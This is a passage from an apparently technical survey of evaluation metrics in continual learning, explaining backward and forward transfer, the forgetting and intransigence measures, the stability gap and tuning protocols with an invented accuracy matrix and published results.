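| Plain sequential training | 53 | 49 | 43 | −8 | −25 | −40 |
| Separate input layer per task | 76 | 72 | 59 | −2 | −11 | −28 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 55 | 59 | 61 | −19 | −17 | −11 |
| GEM | 86 | 88 | 89 | +5 | +2 | −2 |

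With one pass through the data, plain sequential training seems to forget little, but it also learned little. Its average accuracy on a task it had just learned, calculated from ACC and backward transfer, was about 61%. With five passes, this accuracy rose to 81%, then fell by 40 points as the network learned later tasks. The number of passes also changed the ranking of methods, since the network with separate input layers beat elastic weight consolidation by 21 points after one pass but trailed it by 2 after five.

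When training increased from one pass to five, GEM's backward transfer went from positive to negative, although its final accuracy improved. After one pass, it averaged about 81% on tasks it had just learned, so later tasks, which were closely related, could still raise that accuracy. After five passes it averaged about 91%, which left little to gain. A positive score after short training may therefore mean only that later tasks produced gains that more training on the original task would also have produced. *Model Zoo* found both forward and backward transfer with one pass and with many, but accuracy was about 25% worse with one. It makes sense to run at least two training lengths and to report the diagonal of R for each.

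### Choosing settings without looking ahead

Most methods have settings to choose, such as the learning rate or how strongly to penalize changes to old weights. The most common way to choose them is to run the whole sequence with every candidate setting and keep the one with the best final average accuracy on validation data. This lets data from the last task influence how the network learns the first, which would be impossible if the tasks really arrived one at a time.

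Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, avoided this by setting aside three of their 20 tasks for tuning, which they could run through as often as they liked. They then reset the network, ran once through the other 17 tasks with the best setting, and computed every score on only those 17. This works only if the tuning tasks resemble the rest. *Online Continual Graph Learning* (2025) uses the same idea, because in real applications a model has to adapt quickly and can't go through the stream repeatedly.

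If a sequence is too short to set aside three tasks for tuning, tuning on the first task alone is often good enough. *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (Lee, Hellan et al., 2024) compared five tuning rules for five methods that replay stored examples, on four image datasets. When the model was given the task identity, tuning on the first task gave a final accuracy 0.91 points lower on average than tuning on the whole sequence. It also takes much less compute. Trying 90 settings on a ten-task sequence means training on a task 900 times, compared with 90 times if only the first task is used.

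Individual results range around this average from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.6. Many claimed transfers are only a few points, so methods should use the same tuning rule when their scores are compared. Lee, Hellan and colleagues also warn that the rule would fail if the first task were a poor guide to later ones, though this did not happen on their benchmarks.

Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, use a stricter test, tuning on a sequence made from one dataset and evaluating on a sequence of the same shape made from another. In more than 8,000 runs, most of the leading methods failed to reproduce their reported performance, and an older method often beat newer ones. The runs were class-incremental, so the problem may be smaller when the model is given the task identity. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) cites this result as a reason to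 tune on the first task only. It argues that methods with stored examples gain the most from tuning on the whole sequence, because their rules for choosing what to store can then be fitted to tasks that haven't arrived yet.

Cha and Cho also found that many studies tuned directly on the test data. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found that this practice caused significant overfitting on every benchmark tested. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) uses a protocol that makes accidental tuning on the test data difficult. The protocol fixes the data splits, candidate settings, measures and statistical analysis in advance, and includes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the protocol. The software loads the test data only if the hash matches, and it logs every access.

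Unequal memory can also distort a comparison, since a method that stores more old data has an advantage. *LibContinual* (2025) gives all methods the same memory budget and removes two other idealized assumptions. It reports that many methods do significantly worse under these conditions.

### Testing during a task

The accuracy matrix shows the network's performance only at the end of each task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato noted that one can add rows by testing more often, up to once per training example. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested after every weight update and found that accuracy on old tasks often drops sharply in the first few updates on a new task, then partly recovers, which they call the stability gap. It appeared with several methods designed to prevent forgetting, including elastic weight consolidation on a task-incremental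 sequence of digit pairs with separate heads.

Infrequent testing can miss much of the drop in accuracy. In a class-incremental version of the digit sequence, De Lange and colleagues used experience replay and recorded the lowest accuracy that each earlier task reached after the network had learned it. These minimums averaged 73.0% with testing after every update, 77.4% with testing every ten updates and 91.3% with testing every hundred. The gap between final and lowest accuracy also grows as tasks become less alike. On three rotated-digit tasks, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered the final average accuracy by only 6.6 points, but the lowest accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

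According to De Lange and colleagues, accuracy on the old tasks drops at the switch because the network has just learned them, so the stored examples produce almost no error and hardly influence the weights. The new task produces a large error, which drives the weight updates. As the error on the old examples grows, replay influences the weights more and the network relearns the old tasks. Elastic weight consolidation has a similar weakness because its penalty is zero until the weights move. Parameter isolation freezes the weights an old task uses, so it can't have a stability gap.

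Better replay would not remove the stability gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found it even when the network trained on all the data so far, and *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites a study that found it when all the tasks came from the same distribution. Introducing new examples gradually does help. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) raises their weight from zero, which made the drop in accuracy much smaller on a sequence of five two-class tasks.

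The gap matters for transfer scores because the end of a task is an arbitrary moment to test. In the invented example, accuracy on task 1 is 0.70 after task 3, but the matrix doesn't show whether it was rising or falling when training stopped. If it had fallen to 0.55 and was recovering, a few more passes over task 3 would have improved the backward transfer score, whereas if it had been falling slowly all along, more training would have made the score worse.

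Testing after every update is slow, but using fewer test images saves time. De Lange and colleagues found that 1,000 images per task gave nearly the same results as the full test sets. With 100, the results were noisier, which made drops look bigger than they were. On the digit sequence, the largest drop within 100 updates averaged 20.8 points with the full test sets and 27.8 points with 100 images per task. Accuracy falls most sharply right after a task switch, so another option is to test after every update for the first hundred or so updates following a switch and less often after that.

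## Measuring backward transfer and telling it from forgetting

The two standard measures of what later tasks did to an earlier one differ in which past accuracy they compare with the final one. Backward transfer (BWT), as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined it, uses the accuracy just after the network learned the task:

BWT = [(R[T,1] − R[1,1]) + … + (R[T,T−1] − R[T−1,T−1])] / (T − 1)

The last task has no term in BWT because no task follows it. In the invented matrix, accuracy went from 0.80 to 0.74 on task 1, from 0.78 to 0.81 on task 2 and from 0.88 to 0.86 on task 3. BWT is therefore (−0.06 + 0.03 − 0.02) / 3 = −0.017, an average loss of 1.7 percentage points.

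The forgetting measure of Chaudhry and colleagues starts from the best accuracy the network has had on the task. The forgetting of task j after training on task k is

F[k,j] = (highest of R[1,j], …, R[k−1,j]) − R[k,j]

and the overall score is the average over the k − 1 earlier tasks. Here a higher number is worse, and a negative number means that accuracy on the task is at a new high. In the invented matrix, task 1 peaked at 0.84 after the network learned task 2, so its forgetting is 0.84 − 0.74 = 0.10. Task 2 has −0.03 and task 3 has 0.02, which makes the average 0.030.

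### What the best past value adds

Chaudhry and colleagues defend their choice with a sequence of four tasks in which accuracy on the first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after training on each task in turn. BWT is −0.2 and forgetting is 0.3. They object that BWT depends only on the first and last of these accuracies, so it misses the 0.1 that the network gained from the second task.

The objection is fair, but the forgetting measure doesn't show the gain by itself either. Accuracies of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, with no gain anywhere, also give 0.3. The gain appears only when a paper reports both numbers, because the final accuracy cancels when one adds them:

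forgetting + BWT = (best accuracy before the last task) − (accuracy just after learning)

In their example this sum is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. In the invented matrix it is 0.030 − 0.017 = 0.013, which is task 1's rise of 0.04 averaged over three tasks. The sum cannot be negative, so if forgetting is smaller than the average loss in a table, one of the two must be defined differently.

Published tables allow the same calculation. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) splits the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five tasks and reports both measures. For plain sequential training with the task known, BWT was −46.24 points and forgetting was 46.24, so accuracy on every task was highest just after the network learned it. iCaRL, which stores examples and assigns an image to the class whose stored examples have the nearest average features, had a BWT of −1.01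 and forgetting of 2.63 when it could store 200 images. Accuracy on a task therefore peaked, on average, about 1.6 points above its level just after the task was learned, although BWT and forgetting each varied by three or four points between runs.

The forgetting measure tends to overstate forgetting because it uses the highest of several noisy accuracies. Suppose the true accuracy on the first of 20 tasks stays constant, but the measured accuracy varies from stage to stage with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 19 earlier values will be about 1.8 points above the true accuracy on average, so the measure will show 1.8 points of forgetting when there is none. This bias grows with the number of stages, which makes the first tasks in a long sequence look more forgotten than recent ones. BWT doesn't have this bias because it compares two single values.

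*Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2019) objects that the forgetting measure is a difference, as is BWT. A drop from 90% to 80% loses 11.1% of the original accuracy and a drop from 30% to 20% loses 33.3%, yet both count as ten points. In task-incremental learning, chance accuracy matters too. With two classes per task, a network that falls from 60% to 50% is no better than random guessing, so dividing the loss by the original accuracy above chance makes more sense. Task 1's loss of 0.06 in the invented matrix is 7.5% of its original accuracy but 20% of the 0.30 by which it beat guessing.

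Kim and colleagues' other objection matters mainly when the model does not know the task. If a network learns class A, and later a class B that looks like it, accuracy on A drops because the network can now mistake A for B. They do not count this as forgetting. They propose counting an old image as forgotten only if a model trained on all the data assigns it to an old class and the sequential model assigns it to a new one. With separate heads, the network can't assign an old image to a new task's class, so this score would always be zero in task-incremental learning. BWT scores from the two settings are not comparable, partly because the model has more classes to confuse when it lacks the task label. Plain sequential training on the five CIFAR-10 tasks gave a BWT of −96.39 points without the label and −46.24 with it.

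### Other scores with the same names

BWT compares only the last row of the matrix with the diagonal. *FreeMOCA* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of malware classifiers, instead averages R[i,j] − R[j,j] over all pairs in which stage i comes after task j. The invented matrix has six such pairs. Task 1 contributes +0.04, −0.10 and −0.06, task 2 contributes −0.02 and +0.03, and task 3 contributes −0.02, for an average of −0.022. This average includes task 1's dip to 0.70, from which the network had partly recovered by the end. It also gives earlier tasks more weight. In a sequence of ten tasks, the first supplies nine of the 45 terms and the ninth supplies one.

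They then split the score into two parts. Positive backward transfer is the average if it is above zero and zero otherwise. Remembering is 1 minus the size of the average loss, or 1 if there is no average loss. Because the split comes after the averaging, a gain on one task doesn't show in either score if losses elsewhere are larger. The invented matrix gets a positive backward transfer of 0 and a remembering score of 0.978, although two of its six terms are gains. For the same reason, a perfect remembering score doesn't mean that every task kept its accuracy.

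Asadi and colleagues also define forgetting as the size of the average loss, but not all of their results follow this definition. On their Android data, an earlier weight-averaging method, CLeWI, has an average gain of 0.0144 and a remembering score of 1, so its forgetting should be zero, but the table lists 0.0589. The forgetting values match the formula for FreeMOCA but not for any of the competing methods, so the table allows a fair comparison on backward transfer and remembering but not on forgetting.

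Some robot-learning papers report "negative backward transfer", which reverses the sign so that a positive number is a loss. Under the 2017 formula the invented matrix would score +0.017. Chaudhry and colleagues use the same phrase to describe an effect in which forgetting is above zero. A reader who sees "NBT" in a column heading has to check whether higher or lower values are better.

*The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2022) departs furthest from the usual definition, taking backward transfer to be the mean of the accuracies below the diagonal. CLEAR sorts photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014 by date and trains a classifier on ten successive periods with the same 11 classes, so it is a domain-incremental benchmark. Elastic weight consolidation gets a "backward transfer" of 76.5%, which is its average accuracy on earlier periods, not a change in accuracy. On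 the invented matrix, this score is 0.785.

Subtracting the average of the matching diagonal entries turns such a mean into a change. In the invented matrix, task 1 appears three times below the diagonal, task 2 twice and task 3 once, so the matching average is (3 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.78 + 0.88) / 6 = 0.807. Subtracting it from 0.785 gives −0.022, the same as the average over all later stages. For CLEAR, Lin and colleagues give the average of the whole diagonal, which allows a rough version of this calculation. Experience replay averaged 77.3% on periods it had just learned and 79.3% on earlier ones, which suggests a real gain of about two points. Elastic weight consolidation averaged 76.6% and 76.5%, so it gained nothing.

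The table gives all these scores for the same four-task run.

| Score | Value on the invented matrix | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| BWT, final row only | −0.017 | Higher |
| Forgetting measure | +0.030 | Lower |
| BWT, all later stages | −0.022 | Higher |
| Positive backward transfer | 0 | Higher |
| Remembering | 0.978 | Higher |
| Negative backward transfer (sign reversed) | +0.017 | Lower |
| Mean accuracy below the diagonal | 0.785 | Higher |

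A paper should therefore print its formula, and preferably the whole matrix, from which anyone can compute the other scores.

### Gains and losses cancel in the average

An average of −0.017 suggests that the four-task run did almost nothing to the old tasks. The individual tasks show more change.

| | Just learned | Best before the last task | Final | Change since learned | Forgetting measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
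| Task 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Task 2 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.81 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Task 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.833 | 0.803 | −0.017 | 0.030 |

Task 2 gained three points from later training, and the other two tasks lost eight in total. A method that lost 1.7 points on every task would have the same BWT, and so would one that gained 20 points on task 2 and lost 25 on task 1. Someone choosing between these methods would want to know which tasks suffer, especially if some tasks matter more than others. The forgetting measure has the same problem, because task 2's negative value offsets the other tasks' losses in the average.

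Reporting the change for each task and summing gains and losses separately avoids this problem. Divided by the number of earlier tasks (three), as before, the gains come to +0.010 and the losses to −0.027, which add up to the usual BWT. For a long sequence, a plot with one point per task takes little more room than the average.

Noise inflates both sums when gains and losses are added up separately. Suppose a task's true accuracy has not changed, but each measurement of it has a standard deviation of one point. The change between two measurements then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and its positive and negative parts each average about 0.6 points. Every method therefore appears to have both some gain and some loss. Averaging each task's change over several random seeds before splitting it into gains and losses removes most of this effect. The task order has to stay the same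 across those seeds, since a different order changes which tasks come later.

### Good scores that do not show transfer

Even when computed correctly for each task, BWT compares final accuracy only with the network's own earlier accuracy, so anything that lowers the earlier accuracy raises the score. In four common situations, a good score has little to do with one task helping another.

**The network learned the task badly.** A network that scores 0.55 on each of the four invented tasks throughout has a BWT of zero, which is better than the example's −0.017, but its average final accuracy is 0.55, against the example's 0.81. Buzzega and colleagues point out that any method can get this kind of result by raising the weight on its penalty for changing old parameters. Accuracy on the old tasks then holds steady, but the network never learns the new one properly.

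Their own results include a clear case, though from a class-incremental sequence of handwritten digits learned in pairs. With 200 stored images, iCaRL had a better BWT than experience replay (−11.73 points against −21.36), but replay had a higher final average accuracy (80.43% against 70.51%). Working back from these figures, replay's accuracy fell further because it started higher, averaging about 98% on the tasks it had just learned, compared with about 80% for iCaRL.

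The starting accuracy can also make BWT unstable from run to run. On the task-incremental digit sequence, A-GEM, a version of GEM that needs less computation, had a final accuracy of 98.61% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. Its BWT averaged −0.06 with a standard deviation of 2.95. Since the final accuracies barely varied, nearly all the variation in BWT must have come from the network's accuracy just after learning each task.

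Short training makes the problem worse. On CIFAR-10, with all the data available at once and no task labels, the network of Buzzega and colleagues reached 56.74% after one pass and 92.20% after 50. They argue that one-pass experiments on hard datasets can't separate forgetting from a failure to learn in the first place. They also left backward transfer out of their main results because they consider average accuracy exhaustive. That goes too far, since an average can hide a lot. Reporting the diagonal of the matrix next to BWT and comparing it with the single-task references controls for poor initial learning. In the invented example, the diagonal entries for the first three tasks match or exceed the references, so poor initial learning does not explain the small average loss.

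**Training on one task stopped early, and training on a later task continued it.** Shan, Sun and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, trained a recurrent network, which processes its input step by step, on six tasks from neuroscience. In one, the network sees a direction and must respond towards it after a delay. In another, it must respond in the opposite direction. Each trial consists of phases, such as fixation, stimulus and response. One part of the system infers the current phase, and each phase has its own set of weights, so tasks use the same weights during the phases they share.

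When Shan and colleagues shortened the training so that the network switched tasks before it was proficient, its error on the first task kept falling while it trained on the second, but only when the second task used phases from the first. The error did not keep falling with a comparison method that keeps new learning out of the directions of activity that earlier tasks used. They call the result positive backward transfer, and it fits the usual definition because the first task improved without any more of its own data. The pattern across task pairs suggests that the shared weights caused the improvement.

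However, the result doesn't show that the network learned anything from the second task that it wouldn't have learned from more trials of the first. The shared weights were undertrained, and the second task trained them further. GEM's gain on rotated digits fits the same explanation, since it was present after one pass over the data and gone after five.

A control needs two extra runs. In one, the network trains on the first task to the same early point as in the original run, then continues on that task for as many updates as it would have spent on the second. In the other, it trains on the first task until its accuracy stops rising and only then switches to the second. If the gain appears in the original run, is no larger than the gain from continued training, and vanishes when the first task is fully trained, the second task did only what more training on the first would have done. Such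 a gain may still be useful when training trials are limited, but it reduces the training needed on the first task without adding new knowledge about it. If first-task accuracy still rises after full training, the second task has provided something that the first task's data did not.

**The method cannot change its results on old tasks.** Parameter isolation freezes the weights an old task uses, so R[T,i] equals R[i,i] and BWT is zero whatever the tasks are. In Buzzega and colleagues' experiments, progressive networks had a BWT of 0.00 (standard deviation 0.00) on both task-incremental sequences. Every replay method with 200 stored images had a negative BWT on the CIFAR-10 sequence, between −1.01 and −16.39, so progressive networks would top a ranking by BWT. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's separate small networks also had a BWT of zero on rotated digits with one, two or five passes over the data,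 but their average accuracy was just 56%, 64% and 67%. GEM was far more accurate in all three cases, although its BWT was slightly negative after five passes.

Such a method also cannot score above zero. Methods that train the network to keep its old outputs have a similar limit. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato rejected this approach for GEM because it would rule out positive backward transfer. GEM instead checks each proposed weight update against the stored examples of every old task. If the update would raise the error on any task's examples, GEM replaces it with the closest update that would not. Updates can still lower the error on old tasks, so positive backward transfer is possible.

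A backward transfer score is zero by design if every task has exactly the same accuracy before and after later training, in every run. A table should mark these zeros as a property of the method. If a parameter-isolation method has a nonzero score, something the old task depends on is still changing, often the running averages in a normalization layer. Methods with built-in zeros can still be compared by how their diagonal accuracies differ from the single-task references and by how much memory they use.

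**Replay trains the model again on stored examples from old tasks.** Buzzega and colleagues note that this can improve an old task if its accuracy started low. In their experience replay results on the task-incremental CIFAR-10 sequence, BWT was −7.08 points with 200 stored images, −3.54 with 500 and +0.08 with 5,120. On the digit pairs, it was −0.82, −0.36 and +0.03. The later tasks were the same each time, so the improvement came from the old data.

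The same question arises without any storage when old classes return in the training stream. *Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity for general continual learning* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports forgetting and backward transfer alongside accuracy for image-and-text models whose training streams mix new classes with earlier ones. A gain on an old class there may simply come from the new examples of it.

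To separate replay from transfer, one can run the same method with the same stored examples and the same number of updates but replace the later tasks with unrelated ones, such as house numbers after animals. If the old task improves just as much, the later tasks contributed nothing. Training on the stored examples alone is a simpler but weaker control. A network that repeatedly sees only 200 images will overfit to them, which may lower its accuracy and make the real sequence look more helpful than it was.

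### Lost features and a misfitted head

A drop in accuracy can also overstate how much the network lost. The shared layers change while the old head stays the same, so the head may misclassify inputs even when their features still contain all the information needed to classify them.

Suppose the network tells apples from buses with a single feature, +1 for apples and −1 for buses, and the head answers "apple" whenever the feature is positive. If later training flips the feature's sign, the head gets every image wrong, but a new head trained on the flipped feature would get every image right. If later training instead makes the feature +1 for both classes, no head can tell them apart, and accuracy is 50%.

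The same holds with many features. Let h be the list of features for an image and w the weights of the old head, so that the head's output is w·h. If later training turns h into Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, then a head with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw gives exactly the old outputs. Any drop in accuracy comes only from the old head no longer fitting the new features. If A has no inverse, it maps some different lists of features to the same list, and no head can tell apart images whose features have become identical.

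A probe separates the two kinds of loss. For an old task j, the experimenter

1. freezes a copy of the shared layers just after the network learns task j, trains a fresh head on that task's training data, and records the test accuracy P[j,j];
2. freezes the shared layers again at the end of the sequence, trains another fresh head on the same data in the same way, and records P[T,j].

P[j,j] − P[T,j] measures the loss of features, usually called representation forgetting. Subtracting it from the observed loss, R[j,j] − R[T,j], leaves the loss that comes from the old head fitting the features less well.

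Suppose that in the invented example the probe scores 0.80 on task 1 at the time of learning and 0.79 at the end. Then only one of the six points the network lost on task 1 comes from worse features. If the probe instead scores 0.84 at the end, later tasks have improved the features for task 1 by four points, even though accuracy fell by six. This is positive backward transfer in the features, but it counts as a loss in BWT because the head is out of date.

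Davari and colleagues (2022) introduced this comparison in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*. Networks trained with no protection against forgetting often lost little by this measure, even where their accuracy on old tasks had dropped a lot. In some cases, especially in longer sequences, they kept their features about as well as networks trained with methods designed to prevent forgetting, although those methods had looked much better when measured by accuracy alone.

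But a high probe score doesn't prove that the network retained what it learned from the old task. Later tasks may have built general features that also suit the old one, and a new head trained on plenty of data can do well with those. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) test for this in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* by also training a network on a similar sequence without the old task. If the original network still has features specific to that task, its probe should score higher than the second network's. In their image experiments, networks quickly forgot most task-specific features, while the general quality of the features improved as training went on.

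The two results are consistent because a small drop in probe accuracy can hide a large loss of task-specific features if general ones have replaced them. In the invented example, if the network that skipped task 1 scored 0.70, a final probe score of 0.79 would suggest that some features particular to task 1 survive. If that network also scored 0.79, nothing particular to task 1 survives, and any sequence of similar tasks would have worked as well.

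Probes take little compute, since the shared layers are frozen and each image's features have to be computed only once per copy. For the four invented tasks, they require six small heads, plus three more networks for the version that leaves a task out. The fresh head should have the same form as the original, because a deeper head could recover distinctions that the original could not use, which would make the features look better preserved for this purpose than they are.

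The probe needs the old task's training data, which the learner usually no longer has. If some of that data remains, a misfitted head is easy to repair by freezing the shared layers and refitting the head to the stored examples. Without any old data, a network that has kept its features still gives wrong answers on the old task, and its BWT correctly reflects this.

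## Measuring forward transfer by accuracy before and after training

Papers use "forward transfer" for two different scores. One compares accuracy just before training on a task with the untrained reference, and the other compares accuracy just after training with the single-task reference. A method can do well on one score and badly on the other. When each task has its own head, the before-training score measures almost nothing.

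### Accuracy just before training

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed the before-training score alongside backward transfer. Its usual name is zero-shot forward transfer, because the network has seen no examples of the task. With b[i] for the untrained reference on task i, it is

zero-shot forward transfer = [(R[1,2] − b[2]) + … + (R[T−1,T] − b[T])] / (T − 1)

Task 1 has no term because no task comes before it. In the invented matrix, the network scores 0.52 on task 2, 0.50 on task 3 and 0.53 on task 4 just before training on each. The untrained reference scores 0.50 on each task, so forward transfer is (0.02 + 0.00 + 0.03) / 3 = +0.017.

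With separate heads, this apparent forward transfer is only noise. When the network is tested on task 4, the head for task 4 still has its random initial weights. Suppose the head has k output units, one per class, and their weights all come from the same distribution. Shuffling the units would not change that distribution, so for any image each of the k classes is equally likely to get the highest output. The expected accuracy is therefore 1/k, whatever the shared layers have learned. The untrained network's expected accuracy is also 1/k by the same argument, so the expected forward transfer score is zero for every method and every sequence.

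A single run can land far from this expectation, and good features make that more likely. If the earlier tasks have taught the network features that perfectly separate the next task's two classes, a random head can put both classes on their correct sides (100% accuracy), both on their wrong sides (0%), or both on the same side (50%). The task-incremental results of Buzzega and colleagues show this scatter. On pairs of digits with 200 stored images, their replay method had a zero-shot score of +3.23 points with a standard deviation of 5.44, and a close variant had −2.33 with a standard deviation of 5.69, so the difference in sign is not meaningful.

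Lopez-Paz and Ranzato did not expect significant forward transfer in their own experiments, though for a different reason. They gave the network only a task number, which carries no information about how a new task relates to the old ones. Their plain sequential network had a forward transfer score of 0.0093 on permuted digits. It used one output layer for all 20 tasks, so an untrained head can't explain that score. More likely, what the network learned about one arrangement of pixels doesn't help it classify digits in another.

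In their published matrix, the network averaged about 10% accuracy, which is chance, just before training on each new task. The untrained network happened to average 9.2% on the same tasks. Nearly all of the 0.0093 score therefore comes from the untrained network scoring below chance.

In class-incremental learning, the score is usually negative. The network has never seen a case where one of the new classes was the right answer, so it almost always picks an old class and gets close to 0% on the new task, while an untrained network gets about 10% if there are ten classes. Buzzega and colleagues' class-incremental scores ran from about −5 to −13 points. These negative scores don't show that the earlier tasks made the new ones harder to learn.

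The score is informative when a network can make sensible predictions on a task before training on it. This can happen when all tasks share their outputs, so that the output for "7" means the same thing throughout. On rotated digits, Buzzega and colleagues' methods scored between about 52 and 73 points, because a network trained on digits at several angles can already classify many of them at a new angle. The same methods scored close to zero on permuted digits. Both sequences have the same classes and a shared output layer, so the difference comes from how the inputs of one task relate to those of the next.

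Descriptive task labels would also help. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest that a task label could be a paragraph explaining how to solve the task, which could allow a model to solve it without examples, but they leave this to future research. Pre-trained models that classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes can do something similar, since they have no new head to train. For such a model, the untrained reference has to be its accuracy before the sequence starts, which may be far above chance. Subtracting chance instead would count what the model learned in pre-training as forward transfer from the earlier tasks.

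### Averages with no reference

Some papers do not subtract a reference accuracy. Asadi and colleagues average every entry above the diagonal of the matrix and report the result as forward transfer. In the invented matrix the six entries are 0.52, 0.49, 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.53, which average 0.508. This is about thirty times the zero-shot score of +0.017 from the same run, but guessing alone would achieve 0.50. Subtracting 0.50 leaves +0.008, which still differs from +0.017 because the average also includes tests taken two or three tasks ahead. The last task supplies three of the six entries and the second task only one.

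Without a reference, the number depends mostly on the type of problem. In Asadi and colleagues' class-incremental experiments, where each task adds new families of malware, forward transfer was 0.0000 for every method on both datasets, apart from 0.0002 for their own method, FreeMOCA, on Windows programs. In their domain-incremental experiments, where every task is to tell malware from harmless programs, FreeMOCA scored 0.9091 on Windows programs. They describe this as substantially improved transferability, but a network can't name a malware family it has never trained on, whereas it can always answer a yes-or-no question and will often be right if one answer is much more common.

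Comparisons between methods in the same column are safer, because methods that start from the same initial weights share the same missing reference. Elastic weight consolidation scored 0.8838 in the same domain-incremental test, so FreeMOCA's advantage was about 2.5 points.

Ullah, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation*, use the same average for a network that outlines parts of the heart in ultrasound images. They train it on three datasets in turn and measure the overlap between its outlines and an expert's on a scale from 0 to 1. They state that their forward transfer measures absolute performance before training, not improvement over a randomly initialised model.

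The network uses the same outputs for all three datasets, so it makes sense to test it on a dataset before training on that dataset. But the average of these results is hard to interpret. Two of the three entries above the diagonal are tests on the third dataset, which has expert outlines only for the left ventricle. The other tests the second dataset, which also covers the left atrium and the heart muscle. The muscle is a thin wall, so a small error in its outline can reduce the overlap a lot. A high average could therefore mean that the network learned something reusable, or that the left ventricle is easy to outline. Subtracting an untrained network's overlap on each dataset would partly address this, and reporting the three entries separately would add one line to a table.

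### Accuracy just after training

The other score asks whether the earlier tasks left the network better at the new task once it has trained on it. With S[i] for the single-task reference, it is

after-training forward transfer = [(R[2,2] − S[2]) + … + (R[T,T] − S[T])] / (T − 1)

In the invented matrix, the network scores 0.78 on task 2 against a reference of 0.75, 0.88 on task 3 against 0.85, and 0.82 on task 4 against 0.85. The forward transfer score is (0.03 + 0.03 − 0.03) / 3 = +0.010. As with backward transfer, the average hides a loss, here on task 4. The CTrL benchmark scores only the last task of each stream, so this run would score −0.03 under it.

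The head starts out random, but it has trained on the task by the time of the test, so better shared features can raise the score.

*Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, 2020) used this score to compare three methods. The paper's own method, FROMP, stores a few training examples that lie close to the boundary between classes and penalises changes in the network's outputs on them. The other two methods were elastic weight consolidation and variational continual learning (VCL), which keeps a probability distribution over the weights and uses the distribution from the old tasks as the starting point for the next one. The paper used a version of VCL that also stores a small set of examples, called a coreset.

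The sequence had six tasks, each with its own output head. The first task was all of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images. Each of the other five used ten classes from CIFAR-100, with 5,000 training images. Forward transfer has a good chance of appearing when a large first task is followed by small related ones. The table gives results over five runs, in percentage points except for accuracy.

| Method | Final average accuracy | After-training forward transfer | BWT |
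|---|---|---|---|
| FROMP | 76.2% | +6.1 ± 0.7 | −2.6 ± 0.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 71.6% | +0.17 ± 0.9 | −2.3 ± 1.4 |
| VCL with coresets | 67.4% | +1.8 ± 3.1 | −9.2 ± 1.8 |

FROMP and elastic weight consolidation forgot about equally but differed in how well they learned the new tasks, so backward transfer alone would not have distinguished them. VCL's forward transfer of 1.8 points is smaller than its uncertainty. Because these networks had a separate head for each task, the expected zero-shot score is zero for all three methods, even though FROMP's forward transfer measured after training was six points.

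A gain like FROMP's could also occur if the single-task network used as the reference were weak. The averages that Pan and colleagues report imply that FROMP was a point or two less accurate than that network on the first task. The reference was therefore not undertrained, at least on that task, and the gain on the other five is probably real.

FROMP scored −0.07 on pairs of digits, which is unsurprising because its final accuracy of 99% left little room for improvement. On ten permuted-digit tasks it scored −1.9 ± 0.1, so the network learned the later tasks slightly but consistently worse than separate networks did.

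Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's matrix suggests that permuted digits can also give a positive score. Their plain sequential network reached 78% on the first task and averaged 80% on all 20, each measured just after training on that task. Pixel order doesn't affect how hard a task is for a fully connected network with random initial weights, so its accuracy on the first task can serve as a rough single-task reference for the rest. The gain is about two points, in a single run with 1,000 training images per task. The earlier tasks seem to have helped the network learn later ones, even though it scored at chance on every new task before training on it.

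### Intransigence and the opposite sign

Chaudhry and colleagues compare the same accuracy with a different reference. They define intransigence as a model's inability to learn new tasks, and measure it on task k as

intransigence = J[k] − R[k,k]

where J[k] is the joint reference for task k. A lower value is better. They interpret a negative value as positive forward transfer and a positive value as negative forward transfer. If training the joint network is too expensive, they allow an approximation, so a reader has to check which reference a paper used.

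In the invented run, the mean intransigence over tasks 2 to 4 is (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.04) / 3 = +0.027, which means negative forward transfer under this interpretation, even though the run's after-training score is positive.

| | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before training | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.517 |
| Zero-shot forward transfer | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.03 | +0.017 |
| Just after training | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.827 |
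| After-training forward transfer | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.010 |
| Intransigence | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.027 |

The signs conflict because the references differ. Adding the two scores cancels the sequential network's own accuracy:

after-training forward transfer + intransigence = J[k] − S[k]

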